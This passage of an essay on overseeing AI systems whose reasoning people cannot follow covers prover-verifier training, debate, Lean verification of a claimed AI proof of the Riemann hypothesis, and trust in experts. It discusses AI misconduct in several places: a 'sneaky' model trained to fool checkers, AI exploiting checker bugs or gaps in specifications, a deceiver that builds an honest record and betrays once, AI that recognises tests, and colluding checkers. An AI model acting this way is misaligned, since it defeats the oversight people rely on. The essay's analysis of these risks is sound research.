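Another way to help a judge is to train an AI to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Later in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

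The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the larger model to play two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the latest solutions of both kinds.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the "legibility tax".

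This loss of accuracy is a measured case of the trade-off between performance and explanation that Yampolskiy describes. But every school mathematics problem has a short solution that people can read, so the loss came from the training method rather than from unexplainable answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the loss might be avoided if a model reasoned in whatever way worked best and then wrote a separate proof for the checker. That proof would be readable, but it would not be a faithful account of how the model found the answer.

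In the sneaky role, the model's mistakes became subtler with training, and in a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting them. A developer who trained a model only in this role would have a system for fooling people.

### Larger gaps in ability

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were hard to check. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect a verifier can be too limited to check anything.

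Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges in Carro's study, did far worse after receiving Claude Opus 4.5's arguments than before. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025 and found that debate worked best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but that success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

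Developers might avoid one large gap in ability by having each generation of models oversee the next. Kenton and colleagues consider this a realistic way for AI to develop, and it would make their experiment more relevant. But errors could accumulate. If each generation oversaw the next successfully 95% of the time, and one failure made all later oversight fail, a chain of ten such steps would succeed only about 60% of the time.

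Irving and colleagues expected that a judge above some threshold of ability could settle almost anything the debaters could argue about, while the debaters could mislead a judge below it. Researchers can look for this threshold by having people judge debates on subjects that take years to learn, where experts already know the answers. They can't test judges this way on a superintelligence's hardest decisions, because no expert could tell whether the judge was right.

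## Mathematical proofs that computers checked before people understood them

A human judge can get the last step of a debate wrong, but a computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof. As a result, people have sometimes known that a machine's reasoning was correct before anyone understood it. These cases are the best evidence so far about what people can safely accept without an explanation.

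### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were disputing such proofs before today's AI systems existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours showing that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Mathematicians could follow the plan of the proof, but nobody could check all the cases by hand.

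In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. He wrote that earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one from beginning to end and see that it was right. He imagined Martians with a mathematical genius called Simon, who proves so many results that his colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer had the same form as citing Simon, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

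But people also make mistakes about proofs they can survey. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its error went unnoticed until Percy Heawood found it 11 years later. Later work also reduced how much people had to trust Appel and Haken's computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier checked a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People no longer had to trust programs written specially for this theorem.

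### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates this by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a trillion is a million. The hypothesis itself is that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

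On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) reports that the release consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Two days later, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish.

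The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians use Lean, proof-checking software that dates from 2013, to avoid checking the same proof by hand repeatedly. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how anyone found the proof or whether anyone can read it.

### Four checks

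Even so, a proof that Lean accepts may establish less than it appears to. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the new proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared full confidence in the proof. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts check by hand.

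Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a hard theorem easy would be worse, because the proof would succeed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

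The code must also compile, meaning Lean must process every file without errors. Compiling can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people managed to compile the Riemann proof. Compiling it took 21 hours on a high-end rented machine, according to Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

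Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing, for example if it redefines a key term. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Someone still has to read the statement, though. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built tiny Lean files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three passed every automated kernel check, and only a person who read the statement and its definitions could catch the trick.

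The last possibility is a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. People usually guard against this by running several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

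In a 2017 paper on what he calls verifier theory, Yampolskiy argued that verification leads to an endless regress, because every verifier must itself be verified. Con-leche's guarantee does face this regress, but there it ends in two assumptions that hardly anyone doubts: that set theory is consistent and that the computer works properly. Mathematicians already rely on set theory, and a hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same result on many different machines.

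### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The proof at first looked far beyond human understanding. Alpöge said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later, he admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also said that he had not tried to keep the proof short, and bet that most of it was unnecessary.

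Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. This removed only about 8% of it, and the shortened version never compiled. According to Jay, the final argument took up 6.6% of the code. The rest consisted of tools the argument needed, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of the proof in about 76,000 lines. It was about 220 times shorter than the original, and about 15 times shorter than the original's final argument alone. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the rewrite proves exactly the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to read the original and two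 weeks to read the rewrite.

Yampolskiy's second premise is that any account simple enough for people must leave out something relevant. A long first account could easily make this seem true when it isn't, as the rewriting shows. Alpöge's first version was enormous partly because nobody had tried to make it short, and the rewriting lost nothing that the theorem needed. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost as long as that first version, yet specialists have understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s.

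Logic provides an extreme example. A formal system that includes arithmetic can express the sentence "this sentence has no proof in this system shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If the sentence had a shorter proof, a routine check within the system would prove that this proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. So if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. It can be proved within the system by checking every shorter string of symbols and finding that none is a proof, but any proof needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet a person who assumes that the system is consistent can see in a few minutes why the sentence is true.

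Mathematics is a limited guide to other decisions. Mathematicians can replace a clumsy proof with a neat one because either establishes the theorem. But an applicant who asks why a neural network refused her a mortgage needs the reasons that actually led to the refusal, not a neater argument for it.

### Explaining the shorter proof

Shortening a proof also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide was 265 pages long by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, and it proves the estimates from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof doesn't have these gaps, but a reader of the guide still has to rely on the computer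 at each one.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and gives a brief outline. The arithmetical part of the proof puts an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would affect those sums in a way that the bound rules out. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be any to the left either. This outline is accurate and easy to follow, but nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the bound. The proof does this by chaining together a huge number of constructions called theta lifts, an idea that Alpöge credits to Claude.

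Other explanations followed. *On the Fujii conjectures* (2026) cites a preliminary note by Zhang on the proof. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 produce an interactive introduction for lay readers, including a chapter on the proof. On the day the proof was released, the mathematician Terence Tao had announced it alongside two other AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He listed the three by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

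A written explanation needs its own check, because Lean checks only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying Lean proof (described in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A reader could assume that Lean had confirmed the written proof, when it had confirmed a different argument. If a superintelligence supplied a verified proof with a simplified account for people, the account could be misleading even though the proof was sound.

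### A five-page counterexample

On 2 December 2026, twelve days after the Riemann proof appeared, Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The solution was five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that respect addition and scaling. Spinning a globe moves most of its points but keeps the line through the poles in place. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has ordinary notions of length and angle but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the single point zero. Claude constructed a bounded operator that maps no other closed subspace into itself.

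The Lean version has only 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three checkers accepted it. The auditors also read the definitions to check that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples for a broader class, Banach spaces, in the 1980s, so another one of those would not have been news. People now know that two 2023 papers claiming to prove the opposite of Claude's result are wrong, even if no one has found the mistakes.

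Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. So people can fail for decades to solve a problem whose solution they can read in an afternoon. One possible reason for the contrast with the Riemann proof is that a counterexample requires only one object with the right properties, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. Two cases are too few to show which kind of solution a superintelligence would produce more often.

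### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that a derivation nobody understands is a proof in the sense that matters. In *After Math* (September 2026), they asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. After the Riemann announcement, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have generally been intelligible and shareable, and that someone who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's testimony. They grant that mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but say that each of them could in principle check the proof.

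Stepan Nesterov, a PhD student at Stanford, had earlier discussed the opposite view in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. This definition does not require anyone to read the proof. Nesterov compares such proofs with neural networks that play chess, which people still count as programs although nobody can explain what they have learned about the game. But he admits that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever submitted an article that strictly followed Hilbert's definition.

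The objection about testimony applies most clearly to people who have only heard that Lean accepted the proof. People who ran the checkers themselves had to trust their computers, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. Readable proofs are not always reliable either. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that an expert had been reading the draft for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

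Another reply is that unreadable proofs may have readable equivalents. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof is easier to understand when it is short when written using a shared library of definitions and results. For example, a proof that uses the word "prime" is easier to follow than one that repeats the definition every time. The rewritten Riemann proof partly supports him. However, Sernau's team also wrote an edition for human readers that has about 300,000 lines even without its comments, four times as many as the compact one, so people evidently need some things that the shortest proof leaves out.

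De Toffoli and Duede's argument about the value of proofs is stronger than their argument about the word. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. Others adopted those definitions, which eventually appeared in a 700-page book. A proof that nobody understands may contain equally useful ideas, but people can't reuse them until someone finds them.

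But they can use the theorem immediately. In *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, Pintz (2026) has already derived a result about a large class of functions from a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now also rely on thousands of earlier results that assumed the hypothesis was true. This is evidence against Yampolskiy's fourth premise, that people can oversee a decision only if they understand it. Someone who only needs to know whether a mathematical claim is true can safely accept the Riemann proof without understanding it.

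### Proofs about software and about decisions

People can check software in the same way. A developer states in a formal language what a program must do, and a proof assistant checks a proof that the program does it. Con-leche, the verified checker, is one example. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

People can rely on these proofs without following them, but someone has to know what they prove. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would be useful, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or guarantee that the program gives the right answers.

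Developers can easily ask for the wrong guarantee. For example, a developer who wants a program that sorts a list might demand a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this demand. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. An AI rewarded for passing the check could learn to exploit any omission in the requirements.

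In mathematics, too, a computer can check the proof of a statement that nobody has checked. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. This reasoning makes sense for accidental mistakes, which would usually make the theorem false, but it would not rule out a system choosing definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

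If a superintelligence stated a theorem using concepts that people lack, it would have to define those concepts formally, and people would have to understand the definitions to know what it had proved. Yampolskiy's worry about comprehension would then apply to the theorem's statement, even if nobody needed to read the proof.

Many decisions have no adequate formal statement. A bank could demand a proof that its network never changes its answer when only the applicant's religion changes. But the network might still penalise postcodes where most people share a religion, and no formula settles when that is unfair. It is even harder to state formally what would make a thirty-year economic plan good for a country. People disagree about the goal, and a proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the economy, which might not match the real one. A government could ask for a proof that its pension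 scheme stays solvent under stated assumptions about births and wages, but it would have to judge by other means whether those assumptions are realistic and whether the plan is worth pursuing.

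## Trust in experts whose reasoning one cannot follow

When people can't check an answer by proof, they can still ask whether its source is reliable. Patients take a cardiologist's advice without being able to read their own scans, and investors rely on auditors whose working papers they never see. This is delegated trust, in which people have other evidence that a source is reliable and so rely on its judgement without being able to follow its reasons. If it is reasonable to trust human experts in this way, it might be reasonable to trust a superintelligence too. There would then be much less reason to accept Yampolskiy's fourth premise, that people can oversee a decision only if they understand it.

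### Deferring without the expert's reasons

The standard philosophical defence of deferring to experts is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig describes a layperson who has not done the research behind an expert's claim, could not do it, cannot judge the evidence, and may not even understand it. He argues that she can still rationally believe the claim if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. Her evidence is about the expert, for example that he has studied the question for years, rather than about the claim itself.

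Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. People who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has enough time or talent to do it well. He had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper whose 99 authors measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. So physicists already accept results that no one person completely understands, although somebody understands each part.

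Hardwig held that a chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He also thought that an expert's colleagues are much better than laypeople at noticing bias or dishonesty, because they can test the expert's arguments. Both points raise problems for trusting a superintelligence as an expert.

His argument is also about whether to believe experts, not whether to give them power. A patient who believes her cardiologist can still refuse the operation. A government that lets a superintelligence run its pension system may have equally good reasons to believe the superintelligence's advice, but it gives up some of its ability to refuse that advice.

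### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In Hardwig's account, laypeople seem to trust experts blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that laypeople can often find reasons to believe one expert rather than another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings by other experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

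Laypeople usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but they can notice who argues better. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, she probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are a poor guide, because debaters can practise them. A superintelligence would presumably win any argument against a human expert, even when the human was right, so a listener would learn very little from its victory. Judging by who argues better works better if the opponent is another AI of similar ability, as in the debate experiments.

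Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. He shows this with a formula:

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

Here H is the claim, X means that the first expert believes it, and Y means that the second does. The left side measures how strongly their agreement supports the claim. If the second expert blindly follows the first, they will agree whether or not the claim is true, so the last fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds no support.

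Suppose two AIs each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. A "yes" from one AI is 90% likely to be correct. If both say "yes" and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 98.8%. But if the second AI repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, the chance is only about 92%. AIs that share training data and methods may well make the same mistakes, and copies of one model are much like Goldman's followers. A second AI helps most if it reached its answer in a different way, or if it looked for flaws in the first AI's reasoning and would have reported any it found.

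Goldman treats ratings and credentials as another form of agreement. A medical school gives a student a degree when she has mastered the methods and facts that her examiners consider basic. Human examiners could confirm that a superintelligence had mastered human medicine, but they could not examine it on what it knew beyond that. Another AI might be able to, but people would then need a reason to trust that AI.

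Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People could find out who owns a superintelligence and who profits from its advice, but its own aims would be harder to discover. They know what usually corrupts human experts, such as money, reputation and loyalty, and where to look for it. They don't know this about a superintelligence, and its aims might not show up in anything it had done so far.

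Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands. A superintelligence could build such a record by making forecasts, curing patients and designing machines that work, and people could judge the results without following its reasoning.

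*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople who apply criteria like Goldman's will reliably reach better-justified judgements. This doubt is strongest for the first four kinds of evidence, because each requires laypeople to judge who argues well, who is independent or who is biased. It is weaker for the fifth, track records, when laypeople can see the result themselves, such as a patient's recovery.

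### Trusting computations that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. It is "essentially" opaque if that person, given their nature, could never know every such part. Essential opacity resembles Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility, but even an ordinary weather simulation has it, because it performs far more steps than anyone could check.

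Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that opacity alone does not make a result untrustworthy. They adapt Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup will probably be good. In their version, computational reliabilism, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike many reliabilists, Durán and Formanek also require scientists to have reasons for thinking that their tests of reliability are themselves reliable.

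Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to trust a computer simulation. First, scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. Second, they can compare models built in different ways. For example, one team simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with a model of individual people and again with a model of whole populations and the travel between them. If models this different agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either. The third source is the history of similar simulations, including failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

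Some of this carries over to AI systems. People can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens, and compare the answers of AIs built in different ways. But a weather simulation begins with equations that scientists wrote down and understand, so they can test whether the program solves them. There are usually no such equations for what a neural network has learned, and a superintelligence's answers may be hard to check against anything.

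Critics of opaque AI in medicine have argued that even an accurate system, or the doctor who uses it, should justify each recommendation by citing causes of disease and principles of treatment. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, answers that doctors themselves often can't do this. They prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it relieves pain until 1971, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. London argues that in such cases careful evidence that a treatment works matters more than a theory of why it works, especially since medical theories have often been wrong.

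Evidence that a system works can also mislead if using the system changes the conditions under which the evidence was gathered. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One system learned the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the data because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read that system's rules. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other such rules that nobody could see.

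Aspirin also differs from a superintelligence in having no aims. It does not act differently when a trial ends.

### A trial of AI in breast-cancer screening

Medicine also provides one of the best examples of an AI earning trust through outcomes. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

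| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and interim results showed that they had 44% less reading to do. None of this required anyone to know how the AI arrived at its scores, because the trial compared outcomes between similar groups of women.

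The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance. The group with AI also had 65 more known cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later without AI, and others might never have caused harm. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the AI helps radiologists find cancer, but it doesn't yet show that fewer women will die.

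Researchers could gather this evidence because mammograms are numerous and alike, most mistakes affect only one woman, and the outcome is usually known within two years. A radiologist also read every image. A decision about how to restructure a country's economy has none of these features.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald asks whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities, meaning sources that people should defer to because they are much better placed to know. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains that on Hauswald's view, authority depends on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge and does not require beliefs. A medical AI could then qualify if it diagnoses more accurately than any doctor.

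Others think this stretches the idea too far. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems can't be genuine experts and can have at most a weak kind of authority in some contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that something cannot be an authority if nobody can hold it accountable. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, argues that revising human concepts to fit AI, as Hauswald and other philosophers do, does little to answer the important questions.

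People have to decide how much weight to give an AI's answer. Lange considers the view that the AI's verdict should entirely replace the user's own reasons. Suppose an AI diagnoses 95% of cases correctly and a doctor 80%, their mistakes are independent, and each case has only two possible diagnoses. They will disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 83% of those, so a doctor who overrules it whenever they disagree will usually be wrong to do so.

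Lange rejects complete replacement because an AI can miss something a doctor knows, and users may assume that such an accurate system has already taken everything into account. Human experts also hesitate or contradict themselves when a question exceeds their expertise, while AI systems often give no such warning. Lange therefore recommends deferring to the AI by default but withholding trust when the question lies outside the area where people have tested it, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or when the user has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider.

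These rules are sensible for a doctor, but they would work differently for a superintelligence. No person would be comparably reliable, and people would rarely know something important that it did not, which seems to favour deferring almost always. Yet the decisions for which people would most want its help, such as how to govern a new technology, would often be unlike anything they had tested it on. Under Lange's first rule, people should not defer automatically on those decisions.

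### Where the comparison with human experts fails

A human expert's record can deceive people, but other experts can help expose the deception. Bernard Madoff reported steady returns for decades, and many of his clients took them as proof of his skill. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, worked out that the returns could not be real and repeatedly warned the US regulator. The regulator failed to stop the fraud, which collapsed in 2008, but Markopolos could detect it because he could do the calculations himself. If nobody can follow a superintelligence's reasoning, no human can check it in this way.

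One could reply that Hardwig's chain of trust still ends with someone who has the evidence, because his argument allows that someone to be the superintelligence rather than a human. But this reply only addresses whether good evidence exists. To find out whether the superintelligence is reporting that evidence honestly, people would need something like its peers.

Human experts also check one another without meaning to. They trained at different universities, work for competing employers and can build a reputation by proving a rival wrong, so their mistakes and interests are partly independent. If a company ran millions of copies of one AI, the copies would all have the same blind spots and perhaps the same aims, yet their agreement would look like overwhelming consensus.

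A track record also provides only limited evidence. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions without a serious failure, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That is good enough for many purposes, but at that rate a million more decisions could include 300 serious failures. The calculation also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. Programs that play Go far better than any person have lost to amateurs who used strange strategies the programs had never learned to handle. Some decisions can't be part of a record because they happen once or cannot be undone.

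The hardest case is a system that builds a good record in order to deceive people later. If it planned to betray them only once, when it had most to gain, it would answer every earlier question as an honest system would. Its record would be equally likely whether or not it was honest, so the ratio in Goldman's formula would be 1, and the record would be no evidence of honesty, however long it was.

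Track records are still useful, because not every dishonest system would be so patient or careful. A long record rules out incompetent systems and systems that cheat whenever they can. It also rules out a patient deceiver if people sometimes give it what looks like a real chance to betray them and it can't tell that the chance is a test. If a system always recognises tests, people would need other evidence, such as from examining its internal workings.

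Some philosophers think that even a perfect record would justify only reliance, not trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they can't check must trust their colleagues, and that only agents who can answer for their actions deserve such trust. Scientists can be held to account, for example by losing their careers if they fake data. Opaque AI systems now do some of the work but can't be held to account, so Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of science that depends on them. Holding developers responsible may be part of the answer, since it gives them a reason to test their systems carefully, but it doesn't help if they can't tell whether a superintelligence is honest.

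### Conditions for handing work to AI

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considers when developers could hand AI safety work over to AI. The AI agents must be able to do the work at least as well as the people they replace. People must also have grounds to trust either that the agents will keep trying to do it properly until it is finished, or that other AIs watching them would prevent sabotage.

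Clymer proposes handing over first to agents about as capable as the best human experts, not to a superintelligence. This avoids part of the problem, because people can still follow much of what such agents do and compare it with the work of human researchers. The agents would then have to decide how far to trust the stronger systems that came after them.

His standard is also comparative. Developers need to show that handing the work over to the AI would be safer than continuing to do it themselves, not that the AI is perfectly safe. If people are slow or make many mistakes, and other developers are pressing ahead, an imperfect AI could meet this standard. Yampolskiy could object that people who choose the lesser risk have still lost control, which is true but doesn't show that they chose wrongly.

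People can also turn some irreversible decisions into smaller ones with visible results. A government could try a superintelligence's pension reform in one region and keep the old rules elsewhere. The government would learn from the outcome, as in the Swedish screening programme, and could stop if things went badly. Such trials take time, and they don't work for decisions that nobody can try on a small scale, such as whether to release a self-spreading organism.

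Using AIs to check AIs would supply the missing peers. A checker could be a rival company's model, trained on different data and rewarded for finding faults. But people would then need a reason to trust the checker, which could lead to the same regress that Yampolskiy described for verifiers. Durán and Formanek face this problem too, and admit that they can't say where the chain of reliable tests ends.

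In mathematics, the chain can end in a small program that people understand, as it did for the Riemann proof. For advice about medicine or policy, it has to end in less certain tests, such as whether the checkers catch planted mistakes or whether the advice they approve turns out well. Goldman similarly suggests that laypeople who have verified a few human experts by their results can rely on those few to judge many others. But people can run such tests only on questions whose answers they can recognise, a limit that also applies to human judges of debates. Checkers that pass might still miss a subtle fault in a plan for something new, or share the aims of the system they are supposed to check.

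Checking is still useful despite the regress, because each independent checker makes an undetected mistake less likely, and a dishonest system would have to fool all of them or win their cooperation. But adding more checkers cannot replace evidence that at least some of them are honest and competent on the kind of question being checked.

### Institutions that stop being able to judge

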